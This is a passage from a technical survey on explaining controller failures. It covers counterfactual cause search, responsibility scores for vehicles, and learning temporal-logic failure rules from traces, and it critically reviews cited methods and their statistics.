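If no random table succeeds, the program stops after a fixed number of samples and makes a statistical statement instead. For a chosen share p and a confidence of 95%, the number of samples is

N = (1/p − 1) · 1.96².

For p = 0.001 this gives 3,838. After 3,838 failures in a row, the program reports with 95% confidence that at most one in 1,000 of all possible tables succeeds. If exactly one in 1,000 succeeded, the chance of drawing 3,838 failures in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,838, or about 2%.

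Such a result does not justify high confidence that the controller did not cause the violation, although Lu and colleagues interpret it that way. They suggest looking for the cause in the environment, in another component or in a combination of components. But AC2(a) requires only one successful alternative, and there are 20²⁵² possible tables, a number with 328 digits. If one in 1,000 succeeded, the number of successful tables would still have 325 digits. Lu and colleagues themselves warn that a tiny share of a huge search space can contain many solutions.

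The sampling method also makes good controllers hard to find. It picks the thrust for each cell independently, so a random table may push hard left in one cell and hard right in the next. Useful controllers usually act similarly in similar states, and tables that do this are a tiny fraction of all possible tables. On a task that needs more precise control than the mountain car, every sampled table could fail even though an ordinary trained controller would succeed. One successful controller from any source would still show that the original controller's behavior was a cause.

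### Looking for causes in recorded runs

Simulating thousands of alternatives is slow, so Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, search existing runs instead. For a failed run, their program looks for a successful one that matches it except for the suspected decision. They recorded runs of the mountain car controlled by 47 neural networks and of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad, controlled by more than 570. They also recorded a simulated F-16 fighter jet whose autopilot uses model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the aircraft instead of a neural network. Between 11% and 33% of the runs succeeded, depending on the task.

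Comparing all runs with each other becomes slow as the log grows. AC1 and AC2(a) each require only one suitable run, so the program begins with a small part of the log and adds more runs only if it finds none. For AC2(b), which concerns all runs of a certain kind, the program uses abstraction-refinement. It merges similar states into a simpler model that allows at least as much behavior as the log, and adds detail if the model produces a false exception. On Lunar Lander, the program processed 80,000 runs in less than 250 seconds. Without abstraction, a general-purpose logic solver exceeded the 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs, and an ordinary data search did so at 55,000.

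In one pair of Lunar Lander runs, the controller overuses the right engine, and the lander drifts to a horizontal position of −0.32 at a height of 0.15. In the first run, the controller then fires the left engine, and the lander comes down on the pad at −0.02. In the second, it fires the main engine, and the lander comes down off the pad at −0.36. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that firing the main engine was the actual cause of the failure.

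The pair does not isolate the effect of that decision, because the two runs come from different controllers, which may also have chosen differently at every later step. Firing the main engine might have done no harm if the failing controller had steered well afterwards, or firing the left engine instead might not have prevented the violation. The comparison also uses only position, velocity and the action, not the lander's tilt, so the two landers may have been in different states when their controllers chose.

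In the F-16 pair, the aircraft must climb from 1,450 to 1,800 feet within a time limit. The failing flight begins with the throttle at 0.64, then combines full throttle with a sharp upward command. The autopilot overcorrects, and the angle between the wings and the oncoming air falls to −17 degrees, below the limit of −15. The successful flight begins with the throttle at 0 and raises the nose more gently. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour consider the first throttle setting the cause. But the second commands differ too, with the elevator at −25 in the failing flight and −12 in the successful one. A gentler second command might have prevented the violation even with the same first throttle setting.

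A simulator could settle both cases. The analyst would restore the state just before the suspected choice, change only that choice and let the same controller continue. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for this kind of test when AI agents fail at long tasks. A common method for diagnosing these failures is to have a person or a language model read the finished logs and label what went wrong. One tool, AgentLocate, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would change the outcome, but it estimates this from the log without making the correction. Labels based only on logs cannot show whether a step caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

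### Does the log support AC2(b)?

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour also check AC2(b) against the log. Their version divides the variables into Z, which lie on the path from cause to effect, and W, which do not. It requires the failure to occur in every run that contains the suspected decision, matches the failed run on Z, and differs from it on W.

In their mountain car example, W is empty. Two runs cannot differ on an empty set of variables, so no run meets the description and the condition holds for any candidate. They illustrate the condition with a third run identical to the failed one, but that run does not meet the description.

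If W is not empty, the condition is not vacuous, but "every run" means only every run in the log. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour state that they look for causes within a given set of runs. Their correctness theorem guarantees that a cause found in the simplified model is also a cause in that full set, but it does not rule out an exception that the real system could produce and nobody recorded. The log contains only what particular controllers did from particular starting states, and an exception may require a combination that none of them tried.

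The empty condition matters little in a deterministic system, because the failed run recurs if the analyst changes neither the suspects nor anything else. But the causal claim then depends entirely on AC2(a), and the logged pairs do not properly test AC2(a) because they differ in more than one decision. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour also leave out AC3, so they do not require the cause to be minimal.

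*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025), a follow-up, extends the method to systems with random disturbances, using the same three case studies. In these systems, the same decision can lead to success in one run and failure in the next, so a single pair of runs is even weaker evidence. The follow-up therefore uses Luke Fenton-Glynn's definition of probabilistic actual causality and models the system as a Markov chain, in which every step has known probabilities.

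### Causes that involve timing

With a readable model of the whole system, a program can check all alternatives, including those nobody has simulated or recorded. Finkbeiner and colleagues do this for timed automata, which are models with a finite number of modes, and with clocks that measure how long the system stays in each mode. They express the requirements in metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which is related to STL.

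In the main example, two components must never be in a critical section at the same time. The same signal, β, makes a component enter the section and later leave it, and each visit lasts exactly 3 time units. The first component enters at time 1 and leaves at time 4. The second enters at time 2, so they overlap.

To test whether the first component's entry caused the violation, an analyst can remove its β at time 1. The β at time 4 then makes the component enter instead of leave. The second component is in the section until time 5, so the two still overlap and the entry fails the but-for test. Finkbeiner and colleagues solve this in the same way as the puzzle about Suzy and Billy, by keeping fixed the fact that the first component was outside the section after its second signal in the original run. Removing the first signal then prevents the overlap, so the entry alone is a cause.

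Delays can be causes too. The violation would also have been avoided if the second component had waited longer before entering. Since there are infinitely many possible delays, the method builds an automaton that contains every run with a different delay at that point, and a model checker determines whether any of those runs avoids the violation.

The benefit of keeping facts fixed varied between tests. In the smallest version of the example, it reduced the average size of a cause from 1.83 events to 1.2. On Fischer's protocol, a standard benchmark for such models, it changed none of the causes and took four to six times as long. A run with 20 events took about 25 minutes. These times are for small models whose rules are fully known, unlike a neural network that steers a car.

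### Causes that are properties of a run

A list of events can be a poor explanation of a long run. If a controller pushes right for 40 steps, marking all 40 pushes does not show whether each one mattered or whether any one would have been enough. Coenen and colleagues proposed *temporal causality*, which describes the cause as a property of the run, such as "the controller pushes right at least once".

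Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, explain the idea with a small system that can be pictured as a lamp with two buttons, x and y. In the recorded run, someone presses x at every step and the lamp is always on. The effect to explain is that the lamp was on at least once. There are three candidate causes:

- "x at every step" is too narrow. In the closest run that breaks this property, only the first press is missing, and the lamp still comes on later.
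- "y at the first step, or x at some step" is too broad. It describes every run in which the lamp comes on, but nobody pressed y in this one.
- "x at some step" is the cause. The closest run without it has no presses at all, and the lamp stays off.

A run is "closest" here if it makes no unnecessary changes to the recorded inputs. Pressing y at the first step would turn the lamp on without x, but that press is an unnecessary change, so the run with no presses is closer.

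Sometimes there is no closest run. Suppose the effect is that the lamp comes on infinitely often, and the proposed cause is that someone presses x infinitely often. Any run with finitely many presses can be brought closer to the recording by adding another press, so none of these runs is the closest. The original definition covered only the closest runs, so such a cause would satisfy it without any run being checked. Coenen and colleagues avoided the problem by using a more complicated measure of closeness. The 2024 definition instead requires that for every run without the cause, there is another run without it that is at least as close to the recording and lacks the effect.

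The new definition leads to a compact rule. Write σ ≤ ρ if run σ is at least as close to the recorded run as ρ is. Then

ρ belongs to the cause if and only if every possible run σ with σ ≤ ρ shows the effect.

If a cause exists, this rule determines it uniquely, and a program can compute it for finite-state systems. The cause is unique partly because, if several events mattered, they are combined into one property with words such as "and" or "or". Uniqueness also depends on how closeness is measured. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) points out that many alternatives have no natural order. If an elevator could have avoided a problem by going down at either the first step or the second, neither change contains the other, so neither run is closer to the actual one. The paper's logic therefore doesn't require every pair of runs to be ranked, unlike David Lewis's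 original theory of such "what if" statements.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

A crash may involve several vehicles, each with its own controller. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to divide responsibility among them, given one recorded crash and a model of how each vehicle's actions change the situation.

For every step of the recording and every possible group of vehicles, Niu and colleagues suppose that the vehicles in the group take the safest available action at that step, while the others do what they actually did. From the next step on, all vehicles act as safely as possible. They use the model to find the probability that a crash still happens, and add these probabilities over all steps to get a total for each group. A vehicle's contribution is the change in this total when it joins a group. They average the contribution over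 all orders in which the vehicles could join, a method from game theory called the Shapley value, and scale the results so that they sum to 1.

Suppose that in a single step two cars collide at a junction, and either could have prevented the crash by braking. The crash probability is 1 if neither brakes and 0 otherwise. The first car to join the group removes the whole risk and the second adds nothing, so each car's score, averaged over the two orders, is 1/2. Now suppose instead that both cars are heading for a pedestrian, who is safe only if both brake. The first car to join then achieves nothing and the second removes the whole risk, so each car again gets 1/2.

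The score therefore does not distinguish between a driver who could have prevented the crash alone and one who needed the other driver's help. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does, giving each driver 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

The number of groups doubles with every additional vehicle, so Niu and colleagues also offer a faster method. It first keeps only the vehicles that could have reduced the crash probability by changing their own action while the others acted as before. This is a but-for test applied to one vehicle at a time, and it fails in the pedestrian case. Neither car could have saved her alone, so the test removes both.

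The score assumes that everyone acts safely after the step in question, so it also ignores early mistakes that the vehicles could still have corrected. A car that speeds towards a junction is assigned no responsibility for those steps if the cars could still avoid the crash by braking. Niu and colleagues applied the method to simulations of three crashes from the US road safety regulator's records, including one in which a car hits a standing pedestrian. They divided the road into a small number of positions. The method needs a finite model like this, with known probabilities.

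### How far the answer depends on the setup

One failure can have several minimal causes. The overlap in the critical section has four: each component's entry and each component's failure to wait longer. The mountain car search also produced three different repairs. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the definition, since there may be several ways to prevent the same accident. But a tool that stops at the first cause has found only one possible explanation, so an engineer should not conclude that the rest of the controller's behavior was fine.

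The choice of variables matters more, because only a variable can be named as a cause. Lu and colleagues allow only the controller's table to change, so only the controller can be blamed. If engine power were a variable too, the weak engine would be a cause, since a stronger one would have taken the car straight up the hill. Elimelech and colleagues study a simulated car with a neural controller and use the obstacles on the track as variables. Their program looks for a minimal set of obstacles that still reproduces the crash when all others are removed. If the car swerved around one obstacle and hit another, both may be in the set. An engineer can learn from the set what kind of scene the controller could not handle, but not which steering command was wrong.

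The same obstacles can be ranked differently depending on how the variables represent them. Elimelech and colleagues treat each obstacle as either present or absent, while Yaacov and colleagues let obstacles move, so an obstacle counts for more if a small shift would have prevented the crash. In tests with neural controllers in two driving simulators, letting obstacles move guided the search for explanations better than the earlier method did.

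A causal claim is always relative to a set of possible changes, and it is reasonable to choose that set as long as the choice is explicit. An engineer who can retrain the controller but cannot change the hill has good reason to consider only changes to the controller. But because the search never considered changes to the engine, finding that the controller's thrust was a cause does not show that the controller, rather than the engine, was to blame.

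The answer also depends on the simulator, which Lu and colleagues assume is exact. Their procedure undoes changes as long as the car still arrives in time, so it tends to end with a run that barely succeeds. A small error in the modeled slope or engine could then make the repaired run fail. Requiring a margin of robustness while undoing changes would make the result less fragile, but would leave a larger set of changed cells.

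Lu and colleagues tested each repair only from the one starting state they used, and they note that the repaired controller may fail from others. This limits the evidence that the repair works, because the repair changes what the controller does in many states and the next run may begin somewhere else. It doesn't weaken the causal claim, which concerns only the run that began in the tested state.

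## How is a general rule inferred from failing traces?

To predict which other runs will fail, an engineer needs a failure rule. Programs that infer such rules from examples mostly follow the same steps:

1. An engineer chooses the features or the formula language, which determines what a rule can mention.
2. The program collects runs and labels each one as failing or passing.
3. A learning algorithm fits a rule that covers the failing runs and leaves out the passing ones.
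4. The program generates new runs, often near the boundary between predicted failures and predicted passes.
5. It fits the rule again with the new runs included, and repeats the last two steps until its time runs out.

In an invented example, the mountain car's controller succeeds from starting positions −0.58, −0.52 and −0.47 and fails from −0.43 and −0.41. The rule "the car fails if it starts to the right of −0.45" fits all five runs, but so does the same rule with any other threshold between −0.47 and −0.43. A new run from −0.45 would halve this gap whether it succeeds or fails. A run from −0.55 would probably succeed and leave the gap unchanged. But if it failed, it would reveal a second group of failures, which a program that only samples near the boundary would never find.

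Passing runs are as necessary as failing ones. With only the failing runs, the rule "the car fails if it starts to the left of 0" would also fit, because every run starts there.

### Decision rules on the inputs

The simplest failure rules give ranges for a few inputs. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) infers such rules mainly to find spurious failures, which are real test failures on inputs outside the conditions that engineers designed the system for.

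One of their test systems is an autopilot model from the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed Martin. With the autopilot on and in calm air, the aircraft must reach the desired altitude within 500 seconds. Some random inputs violated this requirement and others met it, which left open whether the autopilot was at fault. One of the rules that the program inferred was:

IF PitchWheel ≤ −28 and Throttle ≤ 0.1 during the first 300 seconds, THEN the test fails.

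In these tests, the nose points down and the engine gets almost no power for five minutes. Jodat and colleagues found in the handbook for the aircraft, a De Havilland Beaver, that to climb, the pilot has to set the throttle high enough by hand and the nose must not point down. The failures under this rule therefore reveal no fault in the autopilot, although engineers may still want a safeguard against a pilot who sets the controls this way.

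The rule only describes when tests fail, so the handbook was needed to establish that those failures were spurious. For the autopilot's three requirements, the program produced 56 rules that had no exceptions in the tests it collected. According to the handbook, 47 of them describe spurious failures. The other nine may point to real faults, or they may be spurious for reasons only an expert would recognise.

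One autopilot simulation takes about half a minute, so the program avoids simulating every input. It first simulates a set of random inputs, then adds more inputs similar to those with the rarer verdict, pass or fail. It then trains seven surrogates to predict a robustness score from the inputs, where a positive score is a pass and a negative score is a fail, and uses the surrogate with the smallest average error. If this error is 2 and the surrogate predicts 8 for a new input, the range from 6 to 10 is entirely positive, so the program records a pass without a simulation. If the surrogate predicts −1, the range from −3 to 1 includes both verdicts, so the program simulates the input and retrains the surrogates with the result. The program therefore simulates mostly inputs near the boundary between pass and fail, and the surrogate labels the rest. Finally, RIPPER, a standard rule learner,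 fits rules to all the inputs and their verdicts.

A prediction can miss by more than the average error, so some labels are wrong. In a check on 12 requirements with fast simulations, an average of about 1.4% of labels were wrong. The extra tests were still useful, because the initial tests alone would not have produced any of the 47 confirmed rules.

Jodat and colleagues compared this method with random testing and with two methods that sample the boundary. One fits a regression tree and draws new inputs from within 5% of the tree's thresholds, so if the tree splits an input at 10, the next test uses a value between 9.5 and 10.5. The other fits a logistic regression and picks inputs close to its dividing line. The results are averages over 16 requirements, measured on random inputs. Precision is the share of predicted failures that really fail, and recall is the share of real failures that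 the rules predict.

| How the tests were generated | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 72% | 88% |
| Boundary of a regression tree | 64% | 85% |
| Boundary of a logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| Random testing | 57% | 83% |

With surrogates, the rules gave the correct verdict for 83% of inputs. A precision of 72% means that 28 of every 100 inputs predicted to fail actually pass. A tester who skips all predicted failures would lose 28 passing tests for every 72 failures she avoids. A safeguard that blocks these inputs would block the same 28 harmless ones and still let through 12 of every 100 failing inputs. Precision also has to be compared with the share of inputs that fail. If half of all inputs fail, a rule that predicts failure for everything has a precision of 50%.

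These averages are for complete sets of rules. A rule with no known exception, like the one about the pitch wheel, should do better than average. But the program learned the rule from the same tests that showed no exception to it.

The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of tests. Jodat and colleagues also studied a router that divides internet traffic into eight classes. Because traffic adds up, they let the rules refer to sums of classes as well as single ones, and tried 247 sums. One resulting rule predicts poor quality when classes 5, 6 and 7 together exceed 75% of their combined maximum. A learner restricted to single classes could not have expressed this rule, and a network engineer with more than 25 years of experience said he could not have formulated it himself. The router's source code confirmed that these three classes have priority over the others.

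### Explanations from a decision tree

Kundu and colleagues use the surrogate itself as the explanation, training a decision tree to predict a run's robustness from its starting state and inputs. Each leaf holds the average robustness of the training runs that reach it, and a negative average predicts a violation. To explain the violation, the program follows the path from the leaf back to the root and joins the conditions along the way with "and". In one example, the path contains phi ≤ 4.18 and phi ≤ 7.525, where phi is an input. The second condition is redundant, so the explanation is phi ≤ 4.18.

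If no leaf is negative, the program uses the leaf closest to zero. The result then describes the traces that came closest to failing, although the program still labels it an explanation.

The program next simulates random inputs that satisfy the explanation. If it finds too few counterexamples, it adds the new runs to its data and trains the tree again. These samples fall inside the region of predicted failures instead of along its boundary, so they are more useful for finding counterexamples than for finding where the failures stop.

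The tree worked well as a search method. It led to a counterexample for 33 of 37 requirements, compared with 14 for the neural-network surrogates, which cannot handle many types of STL requirement. In a simulated F-16 that must not hit the ground, finding one counterexample took 400 simulations and 513 seconds. Finding 50 took 500 simulations and 650 seconds, because few additional simulations were needed once the tree had located a region with failures.

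The number of counterexamples does not show how accurate the explanations are, because Kundu and colleagues require only that an explanation's region contain at least one input for which the tree predicts a violation. Many other inputs in the region may pass. They also used a common software library's default settings, under which a tree keeps splitting until all runs in a leaf have the same robustness. Such a leaf often contains a single run, and its explanation is then a list of thresholds around one failure. Long lists are a general drawback of decision trees. In Jodat and colleagues' data, trees produced 40% more rules than a rule learner, with 10% more conditions.

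### Formulas about the course of a run

Rules about input ranges cannot easily express the order of events, for instance that the car eased off after it began to climb. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) infer formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL resembles STL, but its formulas are built from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the thrust is to the right", and have no numerical time limits.

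Some formula always separates the failing runs from the passing ones, provided that no run is in both groups. It can simply list a difference for every pair. But such a list describes the recordings in detail and would be little help with new runs. Neider and Gavran therefore look for the smallest formula that is true of every failing run and false of every passing run. Their program tries formulas with one part, then two, and so on. For each size, it writes the question as a large puzzle with true-or-false variables, which record:

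- which symbol stands at each place in the formula, such as "and", "until" or a basic statement;
- how these places connect;
- whether each part of the formula is true at each step of each run.

Constraints determine the third group of variables from the first two, using the rules of LTL. They also require the whole formula to be true at the start of every failing run and false at the start of every passing one. A SAT solver, a program designed for such problems, either finds a solution, which specifies the formula, or proves that no formula of this size works.

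Neider and Gavran tried this on a protocol with which servers running the software Apache Zookeeper elect a leader. Three servers agreed on a leader when their messages arrived in one order and disagreed when the messages arrived in another. From 20 recordings of each order, the program inferred

¬recv(2,1) U comm(1),

where U means "until". In words, server 1 received no message from server 2 until it had committed to a leader. The formula suggests that server 1 committed too early, before a message arrived that would have changed its choice.

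To get this clear result, Neider and Gavran left out which leader each server had chosen. Otherwise, the smallest formula might have restated the problem, which was that servers 1 and 2 had each chosen themselves. All 40 recordings were variations of only two message orders, so the formula describes what distinguishes those two.

The search for the smallest formula often ran out of time on larger samples. A faster version applies the search to a few runs at a time and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. On 192 artificial samples, it always finished, in 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the smallest possible ones. Both versions must classify every run correctly, so a single mislabelled run can make the formula more complicated.

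### Describing near-collisions between aircraft

In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2017), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues accept some errors to get shorter formulas. They studied simulated near-collisions from the development of ACAS X, which warns pilots about other aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the successor to TCAS, the existing collision avoidance system. The main measure of its safety is the probability of a near mid-air collision.

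Lee and colleagues build a decision tree with a temporal formula at each branching point. An evolutionary algorithm assembles these formulas from a grammar, a list of permitted building blocks, and looks for the lowest value of

f = w₁ · I + w₂ · N.

I measures how mixed the two resulting groups of runs are, N is the size of the formula, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. A group contributes 0.5 to I if half of its runs are near-collisions, and 0 if all or none of them are. A longer formula is preferred to a shorter one only if it separates the runs enough better to offset the added length.

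Each leaf of the finished tree is a category of runs, and the conditions on the path to it describe the category. A small dictionary translates the formulas into English. In the sample tree that Lee and colleagues use to explain the method, one category consists of runs in which

- the advisory is never active while the pilot is responding, and
- at some point, the advisory is active while the vertical rate is less than 2.

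This category illustrates the format and is not a finding about ACAS X. It combines two yes-or-no signals with a measured value and requires them to coincide in time, which a list of input ranges could not do. When there are many failures, categories also let engineers review a few types of near-collision instead of every recording. But the formulas in this tree apply to the whole run, and they can express "at some point" and "always" but not "within five seconds", which would require a richer logic.

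### Learning from one kind of run

Sometimes engineers have examples of only one kind of run, such as successful runs of a medical device, because collecting failures would mean injuring patients. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* why this makes learning harder. The simplest description that fits every example is "true", which also fits every other run, while the tightest is a list of the examples, which fits no new runs.

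Roy and colleagues avoid both extremes by limiting the size of the description and looking for the tightest one within that limit. One of their algorithms learns finite automata, which are small machines that read a run step by step and either accept or reject it. It starts with an automaton that accepts everything. A SAT solver then searches for another automaton within the size limit that still accepts all the examples but accepts fewer runs. The algorithm repeats this until no such automaton exists.

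Suppose that in three recorded runs the mountain car pushes right for 38, 40 and 41 steps and does nothing else. With a limit of two states, the result could be an automaton that accepts any run with only pushes to the right. A much higher limit would allow an automaton that accepts exactly those three runs. The limit therefore determines how far the description generalises, but even with a fixed limit there may be several equally tight descriptions.

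A rule inferred only from failing runs describes what the failures have in common. It may also hold for many passing runs, because the algorithm is given none. Using passing runs as the examples instead produces a description of normal behavior, like the properties that CPSDebug infers.

### Growing a region around one counterexample

A rule can also start from a single failure. In *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2017) look for a range around each of a counterexample's input values such that nearly every combination of values within these ranges also fails.

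The first example is a car with an automatic transmission. Its speed and engine speed must not both exceed their limits of 120 km/h and 4,500 revolutions per minute. Seven throttle settings describe the input, and in the counterexample they are 56.7, 96.6, 91.9, 99.9, 98.6, 95.7 and 69.6.

Diwakaran and colleagues first varied one setting at a time, which suggested that only the fifth mattered and that it could be anywhere between 20 and 100. But when they varied all seven together, the second, third, fifth and sixth had to stay close to their original values, while the first could vary more widely and the fourth and seventh did not matter. The first test was misleading because the other six settings stayed high enough to make up for any single change. The seventh could not have mattered because it takes effect only when the simulation ends.

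To find a box, the program simulates thousands of random inputs. A constraint solver then proposes a box that contains the original counterexample, excludes every passing sample and has a minimum width for each input. The program draws 1,300 new inputs from the box and accepts the box only if all of them fail. If one passes, the program shrinks the box or computes a new one, then repeats the test with new inputs. Reusing the samples that shaped the box would not test it independently. If 99% of the inputs in a box fail, the chance that all 1,300 fail is about two in a million.

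The resulting rules can be short even when there are many inputs. In a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for a person with diabetes, 111 inputs describe the meals, the insulin doses taken with them and the errors of the glucose sensor. One requirement forbids blood glucose above 240 mg/dl for more than 180 minutes. The box around one counterexample restricts only two inputs, the time of the first meal (10 to 12 minutes after the start) and its carbohydrate content (230 to 250 grams). Diwakaran and colleagues suspect that a safety limit on the insulin dose keeps the controller from responding strongly enough.

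However, their list of inputs gives a range of 50 to 150 grams for this meal. Unless the list is wrong, the rule describes meals outside the intended test, and the failures may be spurious in the same sense as the autopilot's.

For another requirement, that the controller must not give insulin while glucose is below 90 mg/dl, the box was barely larger than the counterexample. If small changes make a failure disappear, the failure may be very unlikely in practice or an artefact of the model.

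These boxes are much more reliable than the rules of Jodat and colleagues, but they cover less. Nearly every input in an accepted box causes a failure, but the box covers only failures similar to the one it started from. Diwakaran and colleagues also trained decision trees on their initial samples. The trees covered the whole input space but classified only 66% to 86% of the test samples correctly.

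### Correcting a rule after it has made mistakes

Once a rule is in use, its mistakes can serve as new examples. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses them to revise safety rules for language-model agents that run code or control a simulated household robot. Experts write the first version of the rules, and people label recorded runs as safe or unsafe. A program then broadens any rule that misses an unsafe run, by dropping a condition or adding an alternative, and narrows any rule that raises a false alarm, by adding a condition or an exception.

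In one example, the initial rule flags every network call. It raises false alarms on nine harmless scripts that use a package manager (a tool for installing software), so the program adds an exception for such tools. The rule also misses a script that sends stolen login details over the network by a method the rule doesn't cover, so the program adds an alternative condition for scripts that read login details and contact an outside server.

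The program chooses these changes using a library of 16 to 24 yes-or-no properties for each type of task. It uses inductive logic programming, a method for learning logical rules from examples, to search for the smallest combination of properties that is true of the missed runs and false of the false alarms. It then tests the possible changes on all labelled runs and keeps the best one if it improves the score.

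Ma and colleagues had the program learn rules from 70% of the runs and tested them on the remaining 30%. For code, the rules had 100% precision and 91.7% recall, which give a combined F1 score of 0.957. For the household robot, they had 80% precision and 88.9% recall, an F1 score of 0.842, measured on only 30 runs. The paper's main results are higher, with F1 scores of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for the robot. But the robot score counts all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, so it seems to include runs that the program learned from.

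The methods that use a simulator generate new runs to look for exceptions, but this one finds them only after someone labels a mistake, and by then the unsafe action may already have happened. It is also limited to the properties in its library. If no combination of them separates the missed runs from the false alarms, someone has to write a new property.

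## What can a rule from a few failing traces establish?

One permitted run that fails disproves the claim that a controller always meets its requirement, and one passing run of kind R disproves the rule that all runs of kind R fail. But if kind R contains infinitely many runs, no number of failures proves that the next one will fail.

Engineers usually repeat a failing run before they rely on it, since a second failure from the same input makes a recording error unlikely. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, warn that repeating a run can be difficult with self-driving vehicles, some of which plan their path with a randomised algorithm. Engineers may be able to reproduce a behavior by testing the planner alone and controlling its random numbers, but a whole vehicle is so sensitive to its initial conditions that exact repetition can be practically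 impossible. Even if nobody can repeat a failure, a correct recording of it still disproves the claim that the controller always meets its requirement.

Randomness matters more for failure rules. If the same starting state and inputs sometimes lead to a crash and sometimes don't, one passing run refutes "runs of kind R always fail", but 90% of such runs could still fail. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) therefore learn rules that state a probability, such as "with probability at least 0.9, the robot fetches coffee and then brings it to the office", in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*. Their examples are complete probabilistic models of good and bad behavior, because a single run doesn't show how likely its outcome was.

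### Many rules fit the same runs

Suppose a simulated car has to stop before an obstacle, and it fails from speeds of 22, 24 and 27 metres per second. If these failures are the only data, the rule "every run fails" fits all of them. Neider and Roy (2025), in the survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, call learning from one kind of example ill-posed for this reason.

A passing run at 15 metres per second refutes "every run fails". The rule "the car fails at speed c or above" then fits for any c above 15 and up to 22, but these rules give different predictions for speeds between 15 and 22. A rule of a different form, "the car fails between 20 and 30", also fits all four runs, but it predicts a pass at 35, where the threshold rules predict a failure.

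With few runs, a rule can also fit by coincidence. Suppose there are three failing and three passing runs, and the records contain 20 features that have nothing to do with failure, such as the results of 20 coin flips per run. A feature separates the runs perfectly if it is heads in all three failing runs and tails in all three passing ones, or the reverse. Each of these patterns has a probability of (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, so a given feature separates the runs with probability 1/32. All 20 features fail to do so with probability (31/32)²⁰, or about 0.53. The chance that at least one irrelevant feature separates the runs perfectly is therefore

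1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47.

Measured quantities make coincidences more likely, because the program can also choose the threshold. If an irrelevant quantity has six different values in the six runs, the three failing runs can occupy any three of the six ranks, which gives 20 equally likely arrangements. In two of them, the failing runs have the three highest or the three lowest values, so a threshold separates them from the passing runs. Each irrelevant quantity therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of separating the runs, and the chance that at least one of 20 does is about 88%. Ten failing and ten passing runs would reduce the 47% to about 0.004% and the 88% to about 0.02%. But the risk rises again if the program may combine features with "and" and "or", because it can then try many more rules.

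### The version space

The version space is the set of all rules in a chosen class that give the correct verdict on every recorded run. The term comes from Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, who used the idea in a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. If H is the class of rules and S the set of labelled runs, the version space is

V = {h in H : h gives the recorded verdict for every run in S}.

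For the braking car, let H contain the rules "the car fails at speed c or above" for whole numbers c from 1 to 40. Seven of these rules, those with c from 16 to 22, fit the four runs. All seven predict a failure at 25, so a failure there follows from the data if one of the 40 rules is true. At 18, three of the seven predict a failure and four predict a pass, so the data don't determine the outcome. If the true rule is more complicated than a threshold, all seven can be wrong, even at speeds where they agree.

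More runs usually shrink the version space, but they may never reduce it to a single rule. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) studies when a finite set of labelled runs is compatible with only one LTL formula, apart from equivalent ways of writing it. One of its examples is "eventually p". If p is "the car brakes", the rule could be "the run fails if the car brakes at some point". A rival rule is "the run fails if the car brakes within the first n steps". If n is at least the length of the engineer's longest recording, the two rules agree on every recording. A longer recording in which the car brakes only after step n would separate them, but a rival with a large enough n would still fit all the recordings.

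The same obstacle affects most versions of LTL. Ten Cate and colleagues determined which sets of operators allow finite runs to single out a formula, and found that those sets can express only rather simple formulas. Even with just "eventually" and "and", some formulas cannot be singled out this way.

Whether the runs determine the rule also depends on which rules the engineer allows. Suppose the car pushes right at both steps in a failing two-step run, only at the first step in one passing run, and only at the second in another. If rules may contain only "next" and "and", these three runs single out "the car pushes right at both steps". If rules may also contain "or", then "the car pushes right at both steps, or a warning light is on at the start" fits too, because the light was off in all three runs.

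One remedy ten Cate and colleagues propose is to label a pattern, such as "any number of steps without braking, followed by a step with braking", instead of a single run. One such label excludes every rival with a limit of n steps, whatever the value of n. A person may be able to label such a pattern, but a simulator cannot, because the pattern stands for infinitely many runs.

Many programs look for the smallest formula that fits the traces, which can take very long. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, prove that deciding whether a separating formula of a given size exists is NP-hard for full LTL, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, show that the problem remains hard without "until" and "not" if formulas may combine "next" with "and"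 or with "or", "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or". This holds even when each step has only two or three possible symbols.

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) show how fast the search grows in practice. Their program lists formulas up to a chosen size and keeps those that fit. It generated up to 5.1 million formulas with a limit of eight symbols, and 31.4 million in one run with a limit of nine. That run took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

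### How many runs would be enough?

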